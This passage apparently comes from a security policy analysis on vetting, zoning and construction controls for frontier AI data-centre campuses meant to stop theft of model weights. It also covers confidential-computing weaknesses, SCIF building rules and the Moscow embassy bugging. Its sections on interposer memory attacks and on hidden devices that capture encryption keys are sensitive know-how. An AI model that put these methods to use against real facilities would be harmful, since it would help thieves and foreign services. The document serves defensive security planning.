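The task force is unsure whether a company could carry out the monitoring in California and Illinois. It names three state laws, including California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which lets applicants request a copy of an outside firm's report on them. A company might avoid some of the Act's duties by using its own investigators.

The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees of larger companies the right to ask what personal information their employer holds about them and, with exceptions, to have it deleted. Those rights could easily conflict with keeping a file on why the company has begun to suspect someone. California also refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, which could limit the restrictions that SenL-5 holders accept for the period after they leave.

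Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue if it doesn't. The standard calls for multi-factor authentication at every mantrap, and many secure doors use a biometric scan as one factor. An employer can make consent a condition of the job, so the Illinois law creates a risk of lawsuits but does not prevent the scheme from working.

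These laws will affect a developer's researchers more than the tradespeople at most campuses. Just Security points out that most leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, but a campus can be in a state with fewer restrictions. A company might then find it easier to investigate an electrician who enters the hall once a month than a researcher who works with the weights every day.

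### Foreign nationals and technology control plans

Company vetting could admit people the clearance system excludes. The task force has not worked out how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, but its efforts to do so imply that they could hold SenL ratings. An investigator in the United States may be unable to confirm an applicant's criminal record, debts or former employers abroad, and asking a hostile government for its records would be pointless.

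Just Security proposes that developers use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may use export-controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors, chip companies and universities have relied on these plans for decades. Employers need them because of the "deemed export" rule, under which US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's country of nationality. The rule does not apply to green-card holders, who count as US persons.

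The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. On an AI campus, a plan might allow a vendor's foreign technician to replace a power supply but not to read controlled design documents or use a terminal connected to an unreleased model. Just Security recommends that developers log prompts to their internal models and the models' outputs. Logging only which files people open would not be enough, because a model can generate controlled information that nobody has stored in a file.

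For screening, Just Security draws on a rule in the US arms export regulations that lets some organisations give foreign employees access to military technology after checking them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The employer looks for regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security would add a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the government's criteria for clearance decisions, which include foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

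The main argument for these plans is that they judge people by their contacts and conduct, which lets a developer keep staff it would struggle to replace. Just Security cites a study of researchers who published at leading AI conferences. The study found that 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. A rule that pushed them out could send some of them to Chinese competitors. But the figures cover only researchers, so they are of little use in judging whether a site could find enough American electricians or accelerator technicians.

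The counterargument is that control plans exist to prevent unlicensed transfers of technology, a narrower aim than catching spies. A plan limited to foreign persons would miss a US citizen or green-card holder whom a foreign intelligence service had bribed, so a company would still need SenL or something like it for everyone. The test of substantive contacts also depends heavily on honest answers. An employee who is secretly meeting a foreign official has a strong reason to leave the meetings off the form, and an employer has few lawful ways to discover them.

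Chinese nationals are the hardest case. Existing exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but none covers China. The company must apply for a licence for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. If the technology falls under the arms regulations, the government's policy is to refuse. A researcher can do other work during the wait, but if a vendor sends a Chinese national to fix an urgent fault, the operator would have to ask for someone else or arrange the repair so that the technician never sees anything controlled.

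## The case for a small guarded core and ordinary labour elsewhere

Most people who work on a gigawatt campus never need to touch a machine that holds model weights. If the design gives them no way to reach one, far fewer people need vetting. Supporters of this approach think clearing or escorting everyone is unaffordable and unnecessary. They would spend the money on walls, encryption and a small resident crew.

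The argument combines sources with different aims. Thiergart and colleagues supply the division into Red and Black Zones. They want chips that hide weights from the surrounding computer, but they still require strict vetting for everyone inside. Nvidia sells hardware meant to let developers use buildings whose owners they do not trust. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), describes what strict security could cost the industry. None of these sources proposes a campus of ordinary tradespeople around a guarded core, so that conclusion is an inference from their separate points.

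Few people would work in the core, but it might cover much of the site. Guo and Tomlinson describe fast networks that join accelerators in many racks into a single system, so parts of the model may be in every computing hall during a large training run. The core would also have to include the storage that holds checkpoints and the management computers that control the servers, because a thief could reach the weights through either. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a locked rack is enough, less trusted technicians might work on other machines in the same room.

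### Power and cooling outside the wall

A Black Zone can be in the same building as a Red Zone, so an operator could put transformers, backup generators, chillers and pumps in Black Zones with their own entrances, and run only cables and pipes through the secure wall. This layout is an inference from the zone rules. It would keep most electricians, generator mechanics and cooling engineers out of the secure area, much as nuclear weapons plants fence off construction areas so that uncleared builders can work there.

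Designers would have to plan for maintenance from outside the core before construction starts. Pumps, filters, valves and circuit breakers that need regular attention should be on the outer side of the wall. Liquid cooling makes complete separation difficult because the coolant has to reach the chips, so some hoses and joints will always be inside. Resident staff can learn to replace a hose, but a serious leak may still need a plumber under escort.

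A cooling contractor with no access to secrets can still stop the site by disabling the pumps. Giving each hall its own cooling plant would limit the damage, but Thiergart and colleagues list isolating shared power, cooling and fire suppression among their open questions.

The contractor could also plant a device. Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals, and changes in the power they draw can reveal something about their work. A recorder clipped to a cable outside the wall might pick up either. The SL5 standard therefore requires radio shielding around Red Zones, dedicated equipment to smooth the power supply, and shielded racks for systems that process protected models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. Guards would still have to inspect the outer side of every opening where a pipe or cable passes through the wall, since contractors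 can reach it.

How far a developer should trust the plant staff depends on what it wants to prevent. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the parts of ICD 705 that a site needs depend on whether it is guarding only against theft of weights and keys, or also against sabotage and theft of research ideas. Ordinary workers in the plant rooms are reasonable if theft is the only concern. If a week's outage would be a serious loss, the people who could cause one need vetting too.

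A light version of the government name check might suit these workers, although Mitch and colleagues suggest it for AI developers' own staff in sensitive roles. The agency would tell the company only whether each person had passed or failed. American chemical plants once had to check workers against a terrorist watch list in a similar way, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Such a check could stop a known foreign agent, but not a mechanic with a clean record who accepts a bribe.

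### Repairs without a visitor in the hall

An equipment maker's specialist may be able to identify a fault from data alone and leave the manual work to resident staff. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper, describes what a remote technician can see on two generations of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. When the GPU is in its confidential mode, a technician who logs in through the server's baseboard management controller can see only the card's health and cannot reach the customer's data. The GPU also disables a debugging port and the performance counters, because activity counts could reveal what the chip is computing.

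A specialist can therefore learn that a card is failing without seeing the model, but will probably have less evidence when the fault is subtle. At an SL5 site the specialist could not connect from outside, because Thiergart and colleagues prohibit external connections to the protected network. Resident staff would have to check the health records and take them off the site. A site that allows a remote connection gives attackers a possible way in. Guo and Tomlinson note that researchers have found management controllers that leak passwords, accept commands through insecure interfaces or let an intruder move on to the main computer.

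Newer machines may need less outside help. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a reprint of Nvidia material, describes racks that can test themselves while they keep running.

Repairs can also be done outside the hall. AI servers often come as trays that slide out of a rack, so a resident technician can replace a whole tray and send the faulty one to the vendor's workshop. This would keep most of the vendor's repair technicians out of the hall. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the keys protecting GPU memory disappear when the GPU resets, which should make anything encrypted under them unreadable. Staff would still have to remove any drives from the tray before it leaves. If a chip is too badly damaged to reset, it may be safest to destroy it rather than repair it.

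Faults are frequent, but few need an immediate visit if the software can work around them. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the surviving machines redo only the part of a training step that a failure destroyed. A site with enough spare capacity could leave faulty trays in place and replace them in scheduled rounds, so one pair of trusted technicians could fix many faults in a single visit.

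The main remaining danger is that someone in the workshop might alter a tray's firmware or add a hidden component before the tray comes back. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, but this would not stop a dishonest employee who can sign it. They also call for tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance, and for physical inspection of critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. Sampling is a weak defence against a single altered tray, because if staff test one in twenty, that tray has a 95 per cent chance of going untested.

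Resident technicians would also become more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because they could reach every machine in the core. Replacing hundreds of occasional visitors with a few permanent staff improves security only if the site vets and watches those few more carefully than it could have watched the visitors.

### Weights that only the chip can read

Encryption could in principle protect the weights even from a technician in the hall. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, the weights arrive encrypted, the accelerator decrypts them internally, and it encrypts its output before sending it to the host computer. Someone who stole a drive, tapped a cable or took control of the host would get only encrypted data. If this worked perfectly, the people who need the deepest vetting would be those who control the keys and approve the software, though this is an inference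 and is not stated in the SL5 standard.

Confidential computing already provides part of this protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and that the GPU releases its session keys only after that record passes a check. On Blackwell, encryption covers the weights in the main processor's memory, in GPU memory and on the links between chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's previous-generation H100 left its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected.

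The SL5 standard's statement that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is a little too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in Nvidia's threat model and exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. One of their stated goals is that a device tapping the main memory or the link to the GPU should reveal nothing.

Later in 2025, researchers showed that the protection for main memory could fail against such a device. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. In both, the attacker inserts a small circuit called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. As long as the key stays the same, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same scrambled result. In TEE.fail, the attacker records these results and uses the repetitions to work out secrets. In Battering RAM, the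 attacker makes several memory addresses lead to one physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

Nvidia avoids this weakness on the link between processor and GPU by varying the encryption with every message, so identical messages look different. But because Blackwell relies on the main processor for isolation, an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may be able to reach the weights without opening the GPU. *TEE Anchor* concludes that a fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware, which a site cannot do on machines it has already bought.

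The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says the weakness exists because chip designers deliberately gave up resistance to physical attack to gain speed and the ability to protect terabytes of memory. It therefore advises users to assess the building separately from the chip. Academic designs often rely on the building's security too. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to prove facts about a model running on H100s, excludes attacks that tap memory or physically swap GPUs, both of which a computer technician has the opportunity to carry out.

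This makes the argument for ordinary technicians partly circular. Encryption is supposed to reduce the need to trust them, but it works best where guards already keep untrustworthy people away from the machines. Encryption is still worth having, because a thief would have to bring in a specialised device and fit it inside a server, which is much harder to do unnoticed than pocketing a drive.

### What the 2026 hardware changes

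Nvidia presented its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, in January 2026, with deliveries due from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). The system has since gone into production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

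NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, a product page, describes a single protected area covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Blackwell's equivalent covers at most eight GPUs. NVIDIA says the protected system can reach up to 98 per cent of an unprotected system's performance, so developers have less reason to switch the protection off. The company also offers "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI developer operates and checks dedicated machines while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. If that boundary held against people as well as software, the provider's technicians could be ordinary labour.

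Nvidia's page does not mention physical attacks. Keeping a provider outside the boundary prevents its administrators and software from reading the data, but a technician with an interposer might still be able to. Vera Rubin blocks some of the ways weights could leak, but there is no good evidence yet that it removes the risk from technicians.

Outsiders would struggle to check Nvidia's confidential computing system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works, and they reported their security findings to Nvidia.

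Scale is another difficulty. In 2025 Mitch and colleagues wrote that nobody had deployed confidential computing at the scale needed to train and serve frontier models. They expected the largest data centres to contain millions of GPUs within a few years. A million GPUs would fill almost 14,000 Vera Rubin racks. Each rack would have its own protected area, so traffic between racks would need separate encryption. Tech Edition reports that Nvidia's networking software can encrypt this traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second.

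Thiergart and colleagues go further, asking for an accelerator that isolates its own memory without help from the main processor, detects tampering and can erase its data in response. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the main processor from the components a user must trust. Such features take years to develop, and a developer has to negotiate for them before the chip's design is final. If a campus is filled with Vera Rubin racks, its operator will have to choose technicians to suit the hardware's limits for as long as the racks are in use.

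### The cost of securing everyone

Mitch and colleagues make the most careful version of the cost argument. They studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Sella Nevo, who proposed the national SL5 programme, advised on the study, so it does not come from opponents of strict security.

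Their broadest concern is competition. Very strict rules could slow down even rich developers and help rivals in countries such as China, where the rules may be looser. Smaller American firms might be unable to afford compliance. Vetting would also reduce the number of researchers developers can hire, and every new group of applicants would lengthen the queue for government investigations. Old or incomplete records could lead an agency to reject honest people, while a search for spies and terrorists may miss employees who are careless or want money.

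The study is about AI developers and their staff, so applying it to a campus's tradespeople is an inference, but the costs could well be worse for tradespeople. A contractor on a two-week job needs the same investigation as an employee who stays ten years, and expensive accelerators sit idle if a hall cannot open for lack of cleared electricians.

Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches. They rate binding government standards as the most secure but also the most burdensome for industry, and voluntary self-regulation as the least of both. They think strict standards may be justified if advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, so a reader can accept all the costs and still favour clearances.

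The reply to the cost argument is that the theft of a model cannot be undone. A late opening sets a developer back by months, and a sabotaged transformer takes money and time to fix, but a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the weights can keep them, copy them and run them without safeguards. The loss would be greatest when a developer's models are close to automating AI research, the situation for which Thiergart and colleagues mainly wrote their standard. A newer model would eventually make the stolen one obsolete, but by then the thief could have used the stolen model to build better ones.

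This strongly supports spending heavily wherever someone could copy the weights, but it gives little reason to clear generator mechanics who have no way into the core. The approach therefore depends on the core being truly separate from the rest of the site, including the systems that control the chillers and door locks.

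## Building the site with mostly uncleared workers

A wall around a guarded core gives little protection if a builder left a recorder inside the wall. The American rules for SCIFs still do not require builders to hold clearances when the site is in the United States. They call for American workers, a written security plan and regular inspections, and they let the official who accredits the building add requirements. At sites abroad, some builders must be cleared, mainly those who close up the walls and ceilings.

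A campus with no classified information does not have to follow these rules unless its developer adopts the SL5 standard, which would apply them on an unfamiliar scale. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) describes typical American secure areas as ordinary-looking offices, laboratories and conference rooms. A computing hall full of pipes and high-voltage cable needs far more tradespeople than such rooms do, and its walls have many more holes.

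### The rules for sites in the United States

The detailed requirements for implementing ICD 705 are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (version 1.5.1, 2021). Security planning should begin before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs a contract. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the owner awards the construction contract. The official also approves the design and decides whether the manager's job is full-time or an extra duty for someone already on site.

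*Concept to Clearance* (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), a presentation by architects at the engineering firm AECOM, lists the plan's contents as the risk assessment, neighbouring spaces, control of drawings, purchase and storage of materials, workers, and guarding of the site. The architects advise designers to tell contractors to build to the drawings, not to ICD 705. A drywall crew then doesn't have to interpret a security standard, but the designers have to work out every detail in advance.

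Once work starts, the manager controls access to the site, inspects it periodically and reports any violation to the accrediting official within three business days. The specification suggests identity checks, random searches at the gates, vehicle inspections, barriers and signs that list forbidden items such as cameras. These measures are optional on an American site, but the plan must record the ones the owner chooses.

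Under the citizenship rule, builders "should" be US citizens working for US companies, but the companies may use US persons, which includes green-card holders. When they use non-citizens, the accrediting official must make sure that extra safeguards are in place and that the plan describes them. The Defense Department's building criteria, *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), change "should" to "must" but still accept US persons. They allow only citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check to install and maintain alarms that protect classified information.

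American sites use construction surveillance technicians, who watch the work for hidden devices, only if the accrediting official asks for them. An official who thinks the risk is low can therefore approve a SCIF built entirely by uncleared people, with one part-time manager to inspect it. That may be adequate for a conference room in an office block, but on a site with thousands of workers, one person would see very little of what goes into the walls.

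Most of the work is ordinary construction. The standard SCIF wall has three layers of ordinary wallboard on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation in the cavity and sealant at the top and bottom. A specialist in electronic emissions may also call for a layer of foil or other radio shielding. Any competent drywall crew can build this, so the rules can rely on the general labour market. That crew also has easy access to the wall cavity, which nobody will open again for years.

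The drawings need protection too. *UFC 4-010-05* forbids planners to identify a SCIF on construction documents, although with the manager's approval they may give the space a vague label such as "Controlled Area". The county that grants permits for an AI campus will know it exists, but the owner can still keep subcontractors from learning which hall will hold the weights, for example by giving each one only the sheets for its own part of the job.

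When builders work on an existing SCIF, the owner must put up barriers that keep them away from operations and stop them from seeing in. A campus that opens one hall while building the next would need the same separation for years.

### A revision that has not arrived

The specification dates from 2021, and reports of its replacement conflict. According to Brown and colleagues, a memo issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on 15 January 2025 stopped agencies from reaccrediting SCIFs under older standards. Owners had until the end of 2025 to identify the upgrades their SCIFs needed and until the end of 2028 to finish them. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's client alert, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) called the change the largest update since 2010. They told clients that SCIFs now needed radio shielding built into their walls, ceilings and doors, and that many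 existing SCIFs would have to be completely rebuilt.

*ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, says the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on 4 May 2026. It also says version 1.5.1 still governs, a revised version is coming, and already accredited SCIFs will not be exempt from the revision. If so, the lawyers were wrong to describe a new standard as already in force. Fisher, who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, still gave the 2028 deadline in July 2026 without mentioning the withdrawal.

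The best official evidence is in the minutes of the March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, a joint government and industry committee on industrial security (NISPPAC 2026). An industry member said that a new edition of ICS 705-01, the standard that the specification implements, was due in the first quarter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence does not appear to have issued it. None of these accounts mentions any change to the rules on who may build a SCIF.

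The delay still affects a campus under design. An owner that builds to version 1.5.1 may have to add shielding later, and Stolley and colleagues warn that occupants cannot stay in a SCIF during that kind of renovation. In a computing hall, the developer would have to either shut down the machines and remove the weights or let a construction crew work beside them. Shielding every Red Zone from the start, as Thiergart and colleagues propose, costs more at first but avoids that choice.

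### Stricter rules abroad

Outside the United States, the rules depend on how capable foreign intelligence services are in the country and how vulnerable the building is. The table shows the rules for sites not under an ambassador's authority.

| | United States | Abroad, low or medium threat | Abroad, high or critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US citizens preferred, US persons allowed | US citizens and companies | US citizens and companies |
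| Finishing work | No clearance required | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
| Surveillance technicians | If the accrediting official asks | From the start of SCIF construction or main utilities | Also during work on adjoining public or office areas |
| Share of general building materials that staff may pick at random for the SCIF | No fixed limit | 35 per cent | 25 per cent |

Finishing work includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard, fitting trim and painting. It is the last chance to hide something in a cavity or to notice it, which is probably why the clearance requirement applies to this work. Uncleared workers can still install the main utilities of a new building while surveillance technicians watch. The technicians must observe every point where a utility line enters the SCIF and be present when workers fill in a trench.

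A surveillance technician holds a Top Secret clearance and is trained in both surveillance and the building trades. The trades training matters because someone who has never wired a distribution board will not recognise a part that doesn't belong in it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center does not require technicians if the contractors themselves hold Top Secret clearances, so an owner can either clear the workers or have them watched. It sets no ratio of technicians or escorts to workers. The number of technicians depends on project size, and the site security manager sets the number of escorts case by case.

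American guards with at least a Secret clearance control the gates. They screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment, and make random inspections inside. Local guards may search people and bags under the American guards' supervision but may not move around the site without an escort. Uncleared builders give the manager their biographical details and, where local law allows, their fingerprints. If a worker leaves the project in unusual circumstances, the manager must report it, and the accrediting official considers whether a foreign intelligence service was involved. This reporting rule would be hard to copy on a data centre site, where workers often leave for better offers nearby.

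The rules for materials are meant to stop a foreign service from knowing which items will end up in the SCIF. Cleared Americans can pick a limited share at random from the building's general stock, and can exceed that share only if someone inspects each item. When they buy local goods that nobody can inspect properly, they choose among several suppliers without warning and take items off the shelf. Buyers should avoid returning to the same shop, since a foreign service might notice the pattern.

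Such goods that come from the United States travel with a courier or in a container that reveals tampering. If the courier loses sight of the shipment, the builders must not use it in the SCIF. On arrival, everything goes into a locked store controlled by cleared Americans. These precautions are expensive, and *UFC 4-010-05* tells planners to include their cost in the project budget from the start.

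### The Moscow embassy

The US embassy in Moscow shows what these precautions are for. Under a 1972 agreement, Soviet workers built the frame of a new eight-storey office building there. Soviet factories cast concrete parts for it off site, without American inspectors. Construction began in 1979. American officials expected the Soviets to plant listening devices but thought they could find and neutralise them before moving in.

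In August 1985 the United States stopped the Soviet crews' work on its new embassy in Moscow after technicians found listening devices inside the structure. Some were in the concrete, and parts of the steel reinforcement seemed to serve as antennas. The technicians could not be sure they had found everything. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador plans of the system, but many American officials doubted that the plans were complete.

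US officials argued for years about whether to demolish the building. They eventually chose a cheaper plan, under which cleared American workers replaced the top two floors with four new ones, using materials shipped from the United States. The secure offices opened in 2000, 15 years after the Soviet crews had stopped work, and the reconstruction cost about $240 million. The lower floors stayed in use for less sensitive work.

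A December 1987 law requires the State Department to certify the security arrangements before certain construction begins at American missions. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center still applies this law to SCIFs under an ambassador's authority. Those SCIFs also follow separate State Department standards, and the stricter rule applies wherever the two differ.

The outcome in Moscow partly supports a guarded core, because the Americans were able to use a building they knew was compromised by putting a trustworthy section on top of it. But they had to control every worker and beam in that section, and they did so only after inspection had failed. For an AI campus, this suggests putting more effort into monitoring construction than into searching the walls afterwards.

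The comparison is unfair to American builders in other ways. In Moscow the hostile government chose the workers, owned the factories and could take its time. In Texas or Louisiana, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone on a crew without knowing which wall that person would work on next month. A microphone in a column is useful in an embassy, where people discuss secrets aloud, but a computing hall is deafening and few people talk there, so the service would want a device that does something else.

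A device hidden in a data hall could be more useful to a thief if it recorded encryption keys rather than the model's weights. A large model may take up a terabyte or more, which is hard to transmit secretly, but a typical key is only 256 bits, which a faint radio signal could carry in moments. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen drive. A builder could also leave a weak spot in the shielding or tamper with the wiring of a door lock, and neither would emit a signal that a search team could detect.

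The Moscow embassy case remains most relevant to off-site manufacture. Data centre builders increasingly buy power and cooling equipment as factory-assembled modules, which are quicker to install and need fewer workers on site. A developer that accepts sealed modules from an unknown factory repeats the mistake the Americans made with Soviet concrete, however closely it watches the electricians on site. The American rules do not exempt components made off site, and they include a warning that prefabricated units sold as SCIF-ready may not be.

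### The NSA's data centre in Utah

The closest computing precedent is the data centre that the NSA built at Bluffdale, Utah, from 2011. Its power supply was 65 megawatts, about one-fifteenth that of a gigawatt campus, and it cost roughly $1.5 billion. The Army Corps of Engineers managed construction. Officials predicted 5,000 to 10,000 construction jobs over the life of the project but only 100 to 200 permanent posts.

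Wired reported in 2012 that contractors with top-secret clearances were building the NSA's Utah Data Center. That may refer to the companies' facility clearances rather than to clearances for every labourer. The project shows that an agency with its own clearance system and a classified mission can build a large data centre in its own country. It is weak evidence that a private company could do the same with every worker cleared.

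The project's best-known problem was electrical. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2013 that ten power surges over 13 months had destroyed equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and delayed the opening by a year. Investigators and contractors disagreed about the causes and the remedy. An Army Corps team said the fast-track schedule had bypassed some of the usual quality controls. There is no public evidence of sabotage.

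The failures are a reason for an AI campus to consider security and workmanship together. A rule that excludes good electricians can make a site less reliable, and frequent accidental faults make it harder to spot a deliberate one. If a switchboard fails by accident ten times in a year, an investigator may assume the eleventh failure is also an accident.

### The supply of builders

Current projects need workforces larger than intelligence agencies usually have to manage. When Meta announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak, and more than 6,000 people were working on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, in autumn 2025. Each campus is designed for more than a gigawatt. *Data Centers, AI, and the Urgent Need for Skilled Trades*, which draws on an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey, gives a maximum of 1,500 workers for a typical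 data centre.

Developers are hiring construction workers in a tight market. ITIF's *Construction Industry Facing Worker Shortage Driven by Growth of Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry was short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025, most in skilled trades. Technology companies had more than 400 data centres under development, and the construction firms working on them had backlogs of close to a year. Data centre jobs paid up to 30 per cent more than other construction work. A developer that requires background checks and gate searches must compete for workers who could earn similar pay at a site without them.

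TechEd Magazine reports a government projection of 81,000 job openings a year for electricians through 2034, across the whole economy. Quartz describes the same figure as a shortage, but openings include posts that people leave when they retire or change occupation, and employers will fill many of them. Quartz also reports that nearly one in three union electricians is between 50 and 70 years old, which is more worrying for the long term.

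Smith's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that US data centres will need 140,000 electricians, pipefitters, equipment operators, welders and labourers by 2030. This is total demand across the five trades, not a shortage of electricians, although Smith also says that apprenticeships must expand by 50 per cent to meet it. The Washington Post reports a larger claim by OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who said the company's expansion alone will employ 20 per cent of the current skilled-trades workforce. That looks too high, because a fifth of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians would already exceed the CSIS estimate for all five trades.

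A citizens-only rule could reduce the supply of workers further. According to the National Association of Home Builders, which used census data, foreign-born workers make up about a quarter of the construction workforce and about a third of the building trades. In Texas the share is closer to 40 per cent. The rule would exclude fewer workers than these figures suggest, because many foreign-born workers have become citizens.

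Suppose a site employs 4,000 tradespeople, a third of them born abroad, and 40 per cent of that third have become citizens. A citizens-only rule would exclude about 800 people, a fifth of the workforce. A rule that admitted US persons would keep the green-card holders among those 800. The choice between "citizen" and "US person" could therefore affect the opening date more than most other rules in the construction security plan.

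The loss would vary by trade. Immigrants are less common among electricians than in the finishing trades, such as drywall installation, painting and plastering, and the overseas rules require clearances for finishing work. An American developer that copied those rules would therefore need cleared citizens in the trades where citizens are hardest to find. Paying more would help, and a small core would need far fewer finishers than the whole campus, but the developer would have to recruit them well before the walls were ready.

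### The cost of observers for 4,000 workers

The alternative is to use ordinary workers and have observers watch them. The American rules set no ratio of workers to observers, so the ratios below are assumptions. The example assumes that all 4,000 workers are on site at once during a ten-hour shift. It adds 20 per cent more observers to cover leave and sickness, and assumes that each observer costs $200,000 a year, including benefits, training and supervision. The last column shows how much time an observer has for each worker per shift if that time is divided equally.

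| Workers per observer | Observers on duty | Observers employed | Yearly cost | Time per worker per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 480 | $96 million | 60 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 240 | $48 million | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 80 | 96 | $19.2 million | 12 minutes |

An observer can watch several people at once if they work in the same room, so the last column is pessimistic for open halls and about right for crews spread across risers and ceiling voids. One observer for 50 workers would mostly serve as a deterrent, since a worker can hide a small device in less than a minute. One observer for ten workers could follow a crew closely enough to see what goes into each wall before the crew closes it.

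None of these sums is large for a gigawatt campus, which may cost around $50 billion with its chips. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, $50 billion of idle assets costs about $96 million a week, as much as the densest observation costs in a year. Most of the chips arrive late in the project, so a delay during the concrete work would cost much less. Even so, a developer should be willing to pay for observers if the alternative is waiting for cleared builders.

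Finding observers is harder than paying them. An observer needs to understand the trade, so a developer would have to take up to 480 experienced builders from a labour market already short of them. It would also have to vet them itself. A dishonest observer would be more dangerous than a dishonest electrician, because everyone else would assume the area was safe.

Observers are more useful when they are concentrated on the core. If a quarter of the workforce, or 1,000 people, builds the core, providing one observer for every ten of them requires 120 staff and costs $24 million a year. This is slightly more than the cost of one observer for every 50 workers across the whole site, and it puts five times as many observers on the core. But the core may include every hall that takes part in training, so its share of the workforce could easily be half, which would double the cost to $48 million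 a year.

The savings also depend on keeping the core crew separate from the others. If electricians move freely between the core and the plant rooms, observers have to follow them or check them each time they cross. A separate gate and a fixed crew for the core would simplify the observers' work, but managers could no longer send people wherever work was behind schedule.

Observers should spend most of their time on work that will soon be hidden, such as cables entering the wall, pipes in trenches and wall cavities about to be covered with their last layer of wallboard. Photographing each cavity before it is closed would let a later inspector compare the photographs with an X-ray. For new SCIFs in the most threatened locations abroad, the rules also require a search for surveillance devices. A developer could run the same search before the first accelerators arrive, while it can still open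 a wall without first removing model weights.

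## Repairs, vendor technicians and escorts

Once construction is finished and the accelerators are installed, the people who get closest to the model weights are mostly repair technicians. Some will lack the clearance or rating the hall requires, and sites usually send them in with an escort. Whether that is safe depends on how many repair visits a campus needs and how much an escort can notice during one. Operators of large AI sites do not publish how many repair visits they have, so an estimate has to start from staff totals and from failure rates in training runs and smaller clusters.

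### Permanent staff

Running a campus takes far fewer people than building it. HRTech Edge's *Lightcast Report Warns Workforce Shortages Could Slow the Data Center Boom*, a trade article on research by the labour market firm Lightcast, puts the permanent staff of most data centres at 50 to 400, including operations, maintenance, security and networking. According to the article, automated monitoring and remote management may reduce how many people future sites need.

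The largest AI campuses are mostly above that range. Meta promised at least 500 permanent jobs at its Louisiana site. Microsoft said in September 2025 that its campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would employ about 500 people full-time when the first data centre opened and about 800 after the second. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have only about 100 full-time staff, but the developers enlarged the project soon after. All these figures are forecasts, which companies publish partly to win local support.

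The totals also show little about who employs the staff. At Abilene, Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them. Data centre owners often hire contractors for guarding, cleaning and electrical maintenance, and server makers send technicians when something breaks, who may not be counted in any job forecast. Having several employers on one site complicates both government clearance and company vetting. If the government cleared the workers, each employer would need its own facility clearance. If OpenAI wanted to vet them itself, it would have to impose its rules on other companies' employees through contracts.

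Staffing one post day and night takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. If everyone works shifts, a campus with 500 permanent staff therefore has about 100 people present at once, including guards, office workers and the cooling plant's engineers. That leaves few people free to supervise visitors.

### How often the machines fail

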